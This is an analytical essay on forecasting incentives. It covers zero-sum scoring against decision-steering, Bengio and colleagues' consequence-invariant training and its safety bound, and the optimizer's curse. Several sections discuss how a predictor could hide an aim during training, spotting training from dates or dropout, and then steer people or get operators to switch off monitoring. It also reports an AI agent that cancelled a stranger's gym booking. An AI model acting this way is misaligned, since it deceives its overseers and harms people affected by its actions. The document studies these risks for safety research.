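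Hudson proved that this holds for any number of actions and outcomes and any consistent preferences of the decision-maker. Honest reporting by all forecasters is always an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can improve its expected score by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action that is best for her, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proved that any symmetric scoring rule with this property must have the zero-sum form. Developers who want these incentives therefore have to design the scoring rule to create them, because an ordinary accuracy score will not.

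The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for actions that nobody takes. A forecaster gains nothing by misreporting them, but it also loses nothing if the misreport is small. In the example, one forecaster could report anything from about 8% to 50% for B without penalty. A lower figure would be risky, because the rival could exaggerate B to just over 50%, get the ministry to choose B and win because its forecast was less wrong. If the ministry wants honest figures for several actions, it can choose randomly among them. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this lets the ministry leave out any action it would be unwilling to take.

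The forecasters can also handle many options by comparing one half with the other and repeating this with the better half, so 1,000 options take about ten comparisons. This would let the diner ask about individual dishes.

### The intensive-care example

To illustrate the problem, Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra intensive care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance of dying is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it.

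If the hospital asks for a single forecast, no honest answer exists. When the forecast risk of death is 90%, patients get extra care and only 20% die, but when it is 20%, they get no extra care and 90% die. Ordinary training would keep moving the forecast back and forth across the 70% threshold. A forecaster that maximized its score would report exactly 70%, the highest figure that does not trigger extra care, so the patients would go without that care.

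Asking for two forecasts makes an honest answer possible but doesn't reward it. A single forecaster scores best by predicting a 90% risk without extra care and a higher risk with it. The hospital then sees no reason to provide the care, so the forecaster is scored on the 90% forecast, which is accurate and closer to certainty than the true 20% risk with care.

| How the hospital asks | Best-scoring report | Deaths per 100 patients |
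|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 70% | 90 |
| One forecaster, a forecast for each option | 90% without extra care, over 90% with it | 90 |
| Two forecasters in a zero-sum contest | 20% with extra care | 20 |

In the contest, a forecaster who claimed that extra care was useless would lose to one who forecast 20%, because the hospital would act on the lower figure and find out which forecaster was right.

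### What Hudson's experiments found

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to take actions that looked better to her. Hudson deliberately trained the models on how their forecasts affected her choice, so a model could improve its score by steering her.

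Models trained on an ordinary score learned to do this. They became the most accurate models for the actions she took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. Her results stopped improving at about the time this drop began. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and her results kept improving. The differences were statistically significant.

Hudson created the contest in two ways. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different forecasts. Both prevented steering equally well. In models that had already learned to steer, the version with different forecasts removed the steering faster and more completely. The reason is unclear. The 2024 preprint suggested that training covered a wider range of actions, while the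 published paper suggests that the more accurate forecaster gains from getting an action tried when the forecasts differ slightly.

The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more forecasters or first trained the models on historical data. But they all come from one small artificial world, with a simulated decision-maker that never checked the forecasts in any other way.

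### Where the contest can fail

The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one knows more than the other, it can again have an incentive to steer the decision. Suppose B's true chance of success is 25%, but the second forecaster believes it is 1%. The first can claim that it is 51%, and the ministry will adopt B instead of A. The first forecaster expects to win by about 0.46, because the rival's 1% is an even worse forecast than 51%. If the first had reported honestly, the ministry would have chosen A and the two would have tied. The trader in the developer example had the same incentive to get the manager to choose the option that the market had misjudged.

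Hudson names this assumption as one to relax, but considers it less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model. The experiments with slightly different forecasts offer some support. But those differences were random variation within one network, which is different from one forecaster knowing a fact that the other lacks. Two copies of one model would also share most of their mistakes, which a contest between them would not reveal.

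Acting on the most optimistic forecast also causes trouble when forecasters make honest mistakes, because it favours the action that one of them has overrated most. A ministry with two conflicting reports may also refuse to ignore the gloomier one. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts works with two forecasters if the decision-maker maximises expected utility. It can fail with three or more, because one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest.

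Assuming that forecasters will reach the honest equilibrium is also a strong assumption. Hudson shows where honest reporting is stable, but not that forecasters will arrive there in a complicated setting. The second row of the earlier table, in which both understate A, leaves the forecasters no worse off as a pair. It is unstable only because each could gain 0.22 by deviating. Two forecasters with a shared interest in B might pass up that gain, and two copies of one model could coordinate easily. Hudson proves that groups of forecasters who cooperate to raise their scores do not spoil the result, and sometimes help by exposing a dishonest minority, but the proof does not cover forecasters who cooperate for another purpose.

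All these scoring methods, including the other two ways around the impossibility result, assume that the forecaster cares only about its payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who want the decision-maker to choose a particular action, and designs payments that still make honesty worthwhile for them. Chen and colleagues explain that these payments compensate the expert for decisions it dislikes, in a setting where the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast. The decision-maker would also need to know roughly what the expert wants, and she would not know that about a model with a hidden goal.

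### When a trained model would have this incentive

The discussion so far assumes a forecaster that chooses its report to maximize its expected score. A model fitted to fixed past data can't gain by steering decisions, because the decisions in its data have already been made. If it understates A, it fits the data worse.

Boeken and colleagues support this with a proof. It assumes that forecasts affect outcomes only through the action, and that developers fit the model's forecasts for each action to recorded results using a strictly proper score. With enough data, the forecasts will then be correct for the actions in the records and stay correct when developers retrain the model on data that its own forecasts have influenced. If the records contained both kinds of treatment, the hospital's pair of forecasts would settle at 90% and 20%, whereas its single forecast would keep crossing 70%.

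Hudson's experiments also fit this. The models learned steering because their training included the forecasts' influence on the decision-maker. Removing that influence, which Hudson compares to training on historical data, reduced steering even in models that had already learned it. Having a model compete against an identical frozen copy of itself had nearly the same effect, because subtracting the copy's score cancels the reward for influence.

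Hudson nevertheless gives four ways a model could come to exploit its influence. The first is search, in which the model considers several possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score. A model might do this because its designers built it to or because it learned to during training.

Selection outside the training process can also favour misleading forecasts. Suppose two companies sell forecasting models to the ministry, which renews the contract of whichever has the better Brier score on the programmes it adopted. In the earlier example, an honest model averages 0.25 and one that understates A averages about 0.19, so the ministry would keep the misleading one. This could happen even if the company had trained its model only on old records and the understatement began by accident. LawZero's consequence-invariant training rules out choosing models this way, but a customer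 comparing vendors may not know that doing so is a problem.

A model might also generalise badly from data it could not influence to decisions that it can. On past records, a model that reports what the evidence supports gives the same answers as one that reports whatever will score best, so developers cannot tell from good performance on those records which of the two a model has learned to do. Finally, developers may one day build powerful models by some process other than adjusting them step by step to reduce their errors, and the argument from fixed data might then no longer apply.

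## Whether training can produce a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Two models can give the same answers on every past record even though one of them will start steering people once it is in use. Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce a model that steers. Some expect any sufficiently capable predictor to develop an aim, even if nobody rewards it for having one. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to show that the right kind of training makes this very unlikely.

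### How accuracy could become an aim

If a system's only goal is to predict correctly what a camera will record, its surest strategy is to take control of the camera, show it a blank picture forever, and keep away anyone who might interfere.

Developers can avoid building that system by fitting a model to a fixed set of old recordings and never acting on its answers during training. Seizing the camera then never improves the model's score, so training gives it no practice in doing so. Sceptics reply that this does not settle what the model will do once people use it. To predict well in many subjects, it needs general skills, such as deciding which evidence to attend to, which calculation to do first and when to stop. Training adjusts thousands of these choices until they all serve accuracy. In use, the model has new ways to become more accurate, such as giving answers that persuade its operators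 to buy it more computing power. Sceptics think it would naturally extend its habits to these. It would then be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their results and considers every route to its objective.

The sceptics do not say this must happen. They also warn that training might give the model another objective that happens to produce accurate answers on the training data. AI safety researchers call a part of a trained network an inner optimiser if it searches for outputs that serve its own objective, whatever that is.

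The doubtful step in the argument is that a system that learns to choose its calculations will also learn to choose its effects on people. An accountant who learns to find errors in ledgers very quickly does not thereby learn to persuade clients to keep simpler ledgers. But a system with a sufficiently general ability to plan might treat both finding errors and persuading clients as ways to get the sums right.

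### What gradient descent would penalise

The main reply to the sceptics is that training discourages predictions made to influence outcomes. Gradient descent changes a network's weights in small steps, each of which tends to reduce its error on the training data. Influencing outcomes requires a less accurate prediction at some point. Suppose the data support a 30% chance of an epidemic, but the model outputs 10% because a calm public will be easier to predict. This adds 0.04 to its expected penalty under the Brier score. If the developers also rewarded the model for the easier questions that followed, the lower estimate might increase its total reward. With fixed data there is no such reward, so gradient descent weakens whatever part of the network produced the 10%.

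Sceptics answer that a clever inner optimiser would avoid this mistake by outputting 30% throughout training and 10% once people were acting on its answers. Its training error would be the same as an honest model's.

A hidden consequentialist would fit the training data, but so would models with countless other behaviours. For example, a model could predict perfectly in training and then crash on its first day in use. Nobody expects this, so fitting the training data is no reason to expect a hidden consequentialist. The sceptics need to explain why training would produce one in particular, and they offer the argument about general skills as an explanation.

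Gradient descent also builds abilities gradually. Before a network could reliably detect whether it was in training, it would probably go through a stage of sometimes getting this wrong. If it mistakes training for real use on one question in 1,000, and gives 10% instead of 30% each time, its average penalty rises by 0.00004. Nothing offsets that increase. Gradient descent could remove it by making the network better at recognising training, but removing the scheme altogether looks simpler.

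This reply works well against a clumsy schemer but less well against a skilled one. At one mistake in a million, the penalty is 0.00000004, which could easily be lost in the random noise of training. A network might also learn to recognise its situation for honest reasons before it had any scheme to hide.

It may not be hard for a model to recognise when it is being trained. If the training records end in 2026, a question about an outbreak in 2027 cannot have come from them. Another clue may be dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a network, which developers have used during training. In experiments that LawZero lists among its research, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed networks' activity and found that models could detect dropout, among other disturbances. They discuss whether a model could infer from dropout that it is being trained, whatever data it is processing.

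### A rule against rewarding consequences

Bengio and colleagues start by requiring developers to ensure that nothing in training rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its deployed answers cause or are expected to cause. The rule covers the objective, how the weights are updated and which saved version is kept. It even forbids rewarding a predictor for preventing harm. If the ministry's developers kept whichever version had led to the fewest deaths, they would be selecting for influence over officials.

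The predictor can still learn about consequences. Training can ask it to predict how many parents will have their children vaccinated if the system publishes a 30% risk, and can penalise it for getting that number wrong. But training must not penalise the 30% estimate on the grounds that publishing it would discourage vaccination. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards a system for what its actions achieve, and Bengio expects larger models with longer training to be better at finding actions that earn reward.

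One way to follow the rule is to split the training objective into two parts. The first fits explanations to past data, and the second uses those explanations to train forecasts. A "stop-gradient" prevents errors in the forecasts from changing the explanations, so the model could not learn to treat symptomless spread as common merely because that led to convenient forecasts. Bengio and colleagues have not analysed whether this construction satisfies the formal version of their rule.

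The introduction that LawZero first released says that the predictor "has no stake" in which outcomes its predictions bring about, but the version dated 14 July 2026 says that it "is given no stake". The later wording is more accurate, because developers can withhold a reward without knowing whether the network has acquired an aim anyway.

### Relabelling equally probable futures

Formally, the rule is a symmetry. Suppose a fair coin toss next month will decide whether a new clinic opens in the east or the west of a city, and the data contain no information about the result. We can swap each future in which the coin lands heads with one in which it lands tails, including everything that follows from the toss, while leaving the past unchanged. The prior gives the swapped futures the same probabilities as the originals.

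A training process is consequence-invariant if no swap of this kind makes any difference to it. If it has a 1% chance of turning predictor A into predictor B in one step, it must have a 1% chance of turning A's mirror image into B's mirror image. In symbols, where σ is the swap and ν(B | A) is the chance of going from A to B:

ν(σB | σA) = ν(B | A)

Such training might accidentally produce a predictor that favours the east, but from a balanced starting point it is just as likely to produce one that favours the west. A reward for getting the clinic built in the east would break this symmetry, because swapping east and west would turn it into a reward for the west.

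Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior passes this test, because it depends only on the prior and the data, and a swap changes neither. They require the objective and the training process to pass it, but not the network during training, because a half-trained network makes lopsided errors.

The symmetry protects less when an event has no natural counterpart with the same probability. "An epidemic occurs" and "no epidemic occurs" usually have different probabilities, as do "people keep control of the system" and "people lose control of it". Some other set of futures always has the same total probability as the event, but that set may have no short description, and the symmetry constrains only the answers to questions of limited length. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

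Ordinary neural networks may also break the symmetry. "East" and "west" are different words that appear in different contexts in the training data, so an update that changes a network's answer about one may not mirror the update that changes its answer about the other. Bengio and colleagues believe that designers can write an objective symmetric by definition, but the updates also depend on the network. They concede that the requirement is strong and hard to test from outside, and that they may eventually need to relax it.

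### A random walk that follows its forecasts

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a marker that starts at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each move, the system publishes the chance of a step to the right. If it publishes a figure from 25% to 75%, that becomes the actual chance. Publishing a lower figure makes the chance 25%, and publishing a higher one makes it 75%. Honesty therefore does not determine which figure in that range to publish, and a predictor could steer the marker using only correct forecasts.

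The swap in this example exchanges left and right and replaces each published figure with its complement, so 75% becomes 25%. This leaves the prior unchanged only if all published figures are equally likely under it, which is an assumption of the example. A predictor that passes the test must then publish figures that add up to 100% at mirror-image positions. If it publishes 75% at −2, it must publish 25% at +2. At 0, it must publish 50%.

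The table applies this to four ways of forecasting. Each figure is the published chance of a step to the right.

| What the forecasts do | At −4 | At −2 | At 0 | At +2 | At +4 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the marker alone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Steer it to +3 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | No |
| Steer it to 0 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% | Yes |
| Steer it to +3 or −3, whichever is nearer | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 25% | Yes |

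The forecasts cannot steer the marker to +3 from everywhere, because they would have to push it right at both −2 and +2, which the symmetry rules out. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the symmetry does allow steering it to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. This steering can keep the marker within two steps of 0 about 93% of the time in the long run, whereas an unsteered marker is on average about eight steps away after 100 moves.

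The mirror symmetry also allows a predictor to prefer predictable outcomes. As with the bank forecasts, a predictor could improve its score by making the moves less random, as long as it did so equally on both sides. An objective that rewarded accuracy after deployment would still treat left and right alike. The informal rule forbids such an objective, so developers need both the rule and the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues argue that rewarding consequences breaks the symmetry, but their argument applies to rewards that favour one of two equally probable outcomes. They leave the exact relationship between the rule and the symmetry to future work.

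More symmetries give more protection. In a second version, the positions form a ring, like the hours on a clock, and a random draw after deployment decides where the marker starts. Rotating the whole ring then leaves the prior unchanged, so a predictor that passes the test cannot drive the marker to any particular position.

### The safety theorem

Training that never rewards consequences could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this.

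Designers first specify a harmful event, H, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server or persuading its operators to switch off monitoring. A guardrail then withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would raise the log-odds of H by at least a set amount compared with giving no answer. (If p is the probability of H, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), and adding 0.69 doubles the odds.) A predictor is dangerous if using it behind this guardrail, over the whole period of use, raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit called A_safe, compared with never answering. For that to happen, its estimates of harm generally have to be wrong in ways that let harmful answers through.

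The training objective gives each predictor a loss, which is zero only if all its answers match the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues divide the range of losses into narrow bands, so that the predictors in a band are about equally far from the posterior. They then define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, among networks with random starting weights.
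- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The theorem is that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are only three bands.

| Loss band | Chance that the trained predictor is in it | Dangerous at the start, per billion | Multiplied by training | Dangerous after training, per billion |
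|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle | 30% | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Low | 60% | 2 | 50 | 100 |

The overall chance is the weighted average of the last column, 0.5 + 12 + 60 = 72.5 per billion. R_shell is 4 per billion and C_bad is 50, so the theorem gives a limit of 200 per billion. The limit is higher than the true figure because it combines the worst fraction from one band with the worst multiplier from another.

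Good forecasters are vanishingly rare among random networks, yet training finds them, so initial rarity doesn't prevent training from producing the kind of predictor it selects for. Dividing predictors into bands addresses this objection because training selects for low loss and doesn't directly favor one predictor over another with the same loss.

### When the bound is empty

The bound is only as strong as its two factors, as a few more invented values show.

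| R_shell | C_bad | Limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 (no information) |
| 1 in 10^100 | 10^100 | 1 (no information) |

Even if dangerous predictors are extremely rare at the start, training could make them common. Suppose developers selected for harm until every predictor they produced was dangerous. If such predictors had some chance of appearing at the start, a finite C_bad could still exist and the theorem would still hold, but C_bad would be so large that the limit was 1 or more. Any assurance therefore has to come from reasons to think that both factors are small.

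Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is algebraic once the limit on C_bad is assumed, and that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. LawZero told the public that, under stated conditions, the chance of a dangerous result is "extremely small". That is a judgement about the two factors, since the paper does not estimate either for a real network.

The low-loss bands, which contain the useful predictors, are the hardest to assess. Random networks almost never have low loss, so researchers cannot estimate what fraction of low-loss networks is dangerous by sampling networks at random. If, as the sceptics argue, most networks that predict extremely well do so by general planning that extends to influencing people, then R_shell is large and the bound is weak. The theorem identifies the quantity that the two sides disagree about, but it does not refute the sceptics' view.

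### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because a predictor can be wrong in an enormous number of ways, and very few of them would cause a particular harm. They compare causing such a harm reliably to finding a needle in a haystack, which requires a signal that the search is getting closer.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require the predictor to wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each user, or 10,000 errors in total. If each error independently had a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000. They say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

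However, the number is so small because the errors are assumed to be independent. Suppose one predictor in a million has learned to regard growing emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless. That misunderstanding could produce all 10,000 errors, so R_shell would be about one in a million however many errors the harm required. If C_bad were 1,000, the limit would be 1 in 1,000. An inner optimiser would be another shared cause of errors.

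The paper replies that a systematic misunderstanding must be rare, because it would usually fail the consistency checks on paraphrases and contradictions. But a slightly too narrow idea of harm could pass all of these checks, and people make this sort of error too.

An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, in which the predictors in a band are points on a sphere and each direction is a different way of departing from the posterior. Suppose there are 10,000 directions, of which 100 matter to the harm, and a predictor is dangerous only if at least a tenth of its squared error lies in those 100. If predictors are spread evenly over the sphere, those directions contain 1% of the squared error on average, and the appendix's formula puts the dangerous fraction below 1 in 10^313. If 800 directions matter instead of 100, the average rises to 8%, and the upper bound on the dangerous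 fraction rises to about three in a million.

Real networks use the same weights to answer many questions, so their errors are not spread evenly and tend to occur together on related questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful errors can stop being rare if they lie along "flat" directions, in which a network can change a great deal with little effect on its loss.

They also suggest that the starting weights can help, because a dangerous error requires a confident estimate that an answer is safe, and a new network gives every harm a probability near 50%. However, the guardrail in the theorem compares the estimated probability of harm from answering with that from staying silent, rather than blocking every answer with a high estimate. If a network put both at 50%, the guardrail would block nothing.

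Finally, errors about harm must raise the predictor's training loss, so the paper requires a minimum weight on safety questions. The increase can still be small. Suppose these questions get 1% of the weight and the loss is the squared distance from the posterior. A predictor that reports 5% instead of 40% on one safety question in 1,000 adds only about 0.000001 to its loss. If those few questions are the ones that matter, a dangerous predictor can fall within a very low loss band.

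### Whether training could favour them anyway

The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training has no direct signal toward dangerous predictors. Such predictors could then become more common within a band only if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as gradient size, the local shape of the loss, or the predictor's general capability and coherence.

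Sceptics believe that training favours general skill and that general skill brings aims with it. If that link exists, banning rewards for consequences would not break it. Bengio and colleagues call such correlations accidental and argue that they should be limited, but they support this only with a plausibility argument.

The appendix combines the considerations in a second bound, which applies to each band separately:

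dangerous fraction ≤ exp(K + M + ln N − S)

K measures how strongly the features that training responds to can indicate danger, M measures how far the starting weights favour it, and N is the number of different patterns of error that would lead to the harm. S measures how rare each pattern is. With invented values of 40 for K, 10 for M, 50 for ln N and 200 for S, the bound is exp(−100), or about 4 in 10^44. If S is 90 instead, the exponent is +10, so the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues expect S to grow with the huge number of questions a predictor can answer, and the other terms to depend only on the complexity of the harm. If so, the bound would be very strong, but this is also an assumption.

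Their design offers a more specific answer to the worry that a model will behave well only until it is deployed. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, and its training covers questions about the future and about the effects of publishing its own answers. If the questions people ask later look just like those in training, the predictor cannot tell them apart, so it cannot behave badly only in real use. But a question about a real outbreak in 2027 will contain details that nobody could have put into the training questions, and a very capable predictor might use them to tell that the question is not from training.

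Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could test parts of the argument by training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. They would also check whether gradients or other training features predict which ones are dangerous. If a narrow band of losses contained many dangerous predictors, a claim that R_shell is small would be false. Finding none would not prove the claim, since the search might have missed them. Adding controlled noise to training might stop it from concentrating on dangerous predictors, but that also needs testing.

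Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can use a simpler result that requires no bound on it. As computing power grows without limit, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor eventually will be too. However, this result applies only in the limit, which no predictor in use will have reached.

### What is proved and what is assumed

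The table sets out the status of the main claims.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Relabelling equally probable futures leaves the exact posterior unchanged | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if a finite C_bad exists and training never reaches predictors that had no chance at the start |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued informally |
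| Training does not concentrate on them | Assumed, with consequence-invariance as the main reason |
| The prior and the data favour no particular outcome | Required of the designers |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| The harm needs many coordinated errors, or very large ones | A restriction on which harms the argument covers |

The neutrality of the prior and data matters because the whole argument uses the posterior as its standard for safety. Bengio and colleagues propose a broad prior that favours causal models with short descriptions, and they argue that few such models would support a complicated harm. But someone could engineer a prior or select data so that even an honest report of the posterior would lead people towards a harmful outcome. The paper excludes this case. A designer could also cause trouble unintentionally. In the earlier example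 with two causal stories about a treatment, whether an honest predictor favoured treating patients depended only on the prior.

A posterior could also assign high probability to a hidden malicious agent having produced the data. Bengio and colleagues answer that users could discover this by asking the predictor for its explanations, and that a prediction that an agent will cause harm should make the guardrail stricter. If a network's answers concealed such an agent's plans, they would depart from the posterior, which is the case the theorem covers.

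The assumption that the posterior is safe needs separate support because small risks can accumulate. A guardrail might allow 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of H by 0.001. If these increases added up, the log-odds would rise by 1, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume that this does not happen, and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers.

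The posterior may also lack relevant information. If every record suggests that a drug is harmless, a predictor that recommends it counts as safe under the theorem even if the drug later kills people. If the designers choose a stricter A_safe, the predictors that pass can do less harm, but more predictors count as dangerous, and the bound may get weaker.

The restriction to coordinated harms excludes some serious ones. For example, the argument about 10,000 coordinated errors does not cover a single mistaken answer that could lead a factory to release a contaminated vaccine. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also exclude deliberate misuse, questions designed to manipulate the predictor, interactions between several predictors, and agents built on top of a predictor. They accept that the predictor might have knowledge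 it cannot express, and they leave corrections for limited data and computing power to later work.

### No working version yet

Nobody outside the project seems to have published an assessment of the theorem by late November 2026, though a less prominent one may exist. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, mentioned critics who doubted that the approach would work technically in practice or arrive in time to matter. Those doubts were about Scientist AI in general, because the formal paper had not yet come out. Bengio said at the time that AI companies did not really understand his proposal, partly because he had not released the mathematics.

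LawZero does not appear to have published an implementation either, and its research page listed none in late November 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic article from 10 November, reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In the April interview, Bengio told Wiblin that the coming year or two would require a lot of engineering and more computing power. By then LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, but training a model to compete with the leading ones would cost billions.

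## Acting on a predictor's answers

A few lines of code can make a predictor with no aim of its own part of a system that has one. The code lists the ministry's possible actions, gets the probability of each outcome under each action from the predictor, weights each probability by how good or bad the outcome is, and carries out the action with the highest total.

The predictor and this code together make an agent, because the combined system selects its outputs for their effects. If vaccination stopped preventing epidemics, the system would stop choosing it. The rule in the code determines the system's goals. If a programmer reversed the signs of the weights, the code would use the same honest probabilities to choose the policy most likely to cause an epidemic. So even if we show that training gives the predictor no aim, we can't infer from this what the combined system will pursue.

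### One decision, with values from a person

Suppose the predictor's original figures for the ministry's three policies correctly describe the effects of adopting each one. They don't say how bad an epidemic would be or how much the ministry should pay to avoid one, so an official has to supply those values. The table shows the expected total cost of each policy in millions of euros, for three answers she might give. (The costs are illustrative, as are the other ministry figures below.)

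| Policy | Chance of an epidemic | Cost of the policy | Total if an epidemic costs 1,000 | Total if it costs 500 | Total if it costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 30% | 0 | 300 | 150 | 90 |
| Vaccinate | 12% | 100 | 220 | 160 | 136 |
| Screen travellers | 25% | 20 | 270 | 145 | 95 |

If she enters 1,000 as the cost of an epidemic, the code chooses to vaccinate. If she counts hospital bills and lost working days but forgets the deaths, and so enters 300, the code chooses to change nothing. That choice costs 80 million more on average than vaccinating, by the values she would have given on reflection, even though every probability was honest and correct.

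Small errors matter less. The code chooses vaccination whenever the cost of an epidemic is above about 615, so entering 700 instead of 1,000 doesn't change the decision. The model's estimate can also be somewhat wrong without changing it. With the cost at 1,000, the code would choose screening only if the model put the risk under vaccination above 17%, instead of 12%.

A short list of options also limits the damage from a bad value. If the code searches thousands of actions, it is more likely to find one that scores well because of something the official left out. Suppose the official asks for the chance that the ministry will declare an epidemic. Abolishing the testing programme would bring that chance close to zero and save money, and an honest predictor would report that.

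In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe a real case of this kind that ABC News had reported. An Australian man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the first person's, which moved the man up to third. He told it to undo this, but it could not restore the reservation. A predictor combined with a rule that scored only his place on the waiting list could have done the same, because the score would not have penalized cancelling someone else's reservation.

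### The optimizer's curse

Searching many options causes a different problem even when the values are right. Suppose the code scores 1,000 policies that would each save 100 lives. The estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 lives. The code picks the policy with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest overestimate. On average, that policy will appear to save about 132 lives, an overestimate of about 3.2 standard deviations, based on Chen and Tyler's (1999) approximation for the largest of many random draws.

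Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it is general. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best policy, which is right on average. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best policy's true value, and the chosen policy's true value can't exceed that. Anyone who always picks the policy with the highest estimate should therefore expect it to do worse than estimated on average, or at best to match the estimate.

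The overestimate grows with the number of options, though ever more slowly. The figures below are for options that are all equally good.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the top-rated one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |
| 1,000 | about 3.2 |

The overestimate is smaller when the options differ. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These results come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which had put the first average at 0.22 because of an error in the simulation.

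Errors that all the options share also do less harm. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces an example in which two options are equally good, and an analyst is equally likely to rate each one too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75% of the time. If the errors always match, this falls to 50%, and the chosen option's estimate is right on average. Similarly, if the ministry's predictor overestimates how fast the infection spreads, it may overrate all the vaccination plans alike, without favouring any of them.

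When the 1,000 policies are equally good, the ministry loses nothing by its choice, although it may pay for a policy expecting to save 132 lives and save only 100. When some estimates are less reliable than others, the ministry can choose a worse policy. titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you* that an uncertain option can rank above a better one because its estimate has larger errors.

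A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label and contains 50 coins. Nine others each contain 45, but the writer changed the number on each label by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, which produced labels from 36 to 60. Someone who picks the highest label gets 45 coins, five fewer than the exactly labelled box holds. In the ministry's search, the boxes with unreliable labels are like policies that hardly any country has tried, so choosing the highest estimate tends to favour the policies whose estimates are least reliable.

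### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, using Bayes' rule. Let m be the average number of lives that policies of this kind save, t the standard deviation of their true values, and e the standard deviation of the estimate's error. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the corrected estimate is

m + (estimate − m) × t² / (t² + e²)

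In an example with m = 100 and t = 10, policy A has an estimate of 120 lives with an error of 5, and policy B has an estimate of 132 with an error of 20. The formula cuts A's estimate to 116 and B's to about 106, which puts A ahead. If the prior and the error sizes are right, someone who always picks the highest corrected estimate will not be disappointed on average, however many options there are.

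This helps LawZero's design, because the Bayesian posterior already includes the correction. If the prior were sound, a search over exact posterior estimates would not suffer from the curse. But a trained network only approximates the posterior, and a search will favour actions that the network overrates. Bengio and colleagues argue that confident mistakes become rare across the questions people ask, but this helps much less when a program generates the questions. If the predictor wildly overrates one action in 10,000, an official who compares three policies at a time will come across such an action about once in 3,300 decisions. A program that scores 10,000 actions for every decision will score one such action per decision, on average, and will probably choose it.

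The correction also depends on a prior that somebody has to supply, and Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. If the ministry believed that policies like B typically save 130 lives instead of 100, B's corrected estimate would be about 130 and B would again rank first. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, study this problem in large-scale online experiments at Meta. They warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection, and propose a separate adjustment for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

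The best correction also depends on the objective, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026), which separates two forms of the winner's curse (a closely related bias in the estimates for selected options) from regret (the loss from failing to pick the best option). A ministry budgeting for a policy it has already chosen needs a good estimate for that policy. If it is still choosing, it needs the right ranking, and correcting every estimate by the same amount would not change the ranking.

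Ben-Haim's suggestion avoids probabilities. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the option that can tolerate the largest errors and still reach it. She has to decide what counts as acceptable, and she may give up a much better option that is less certain.

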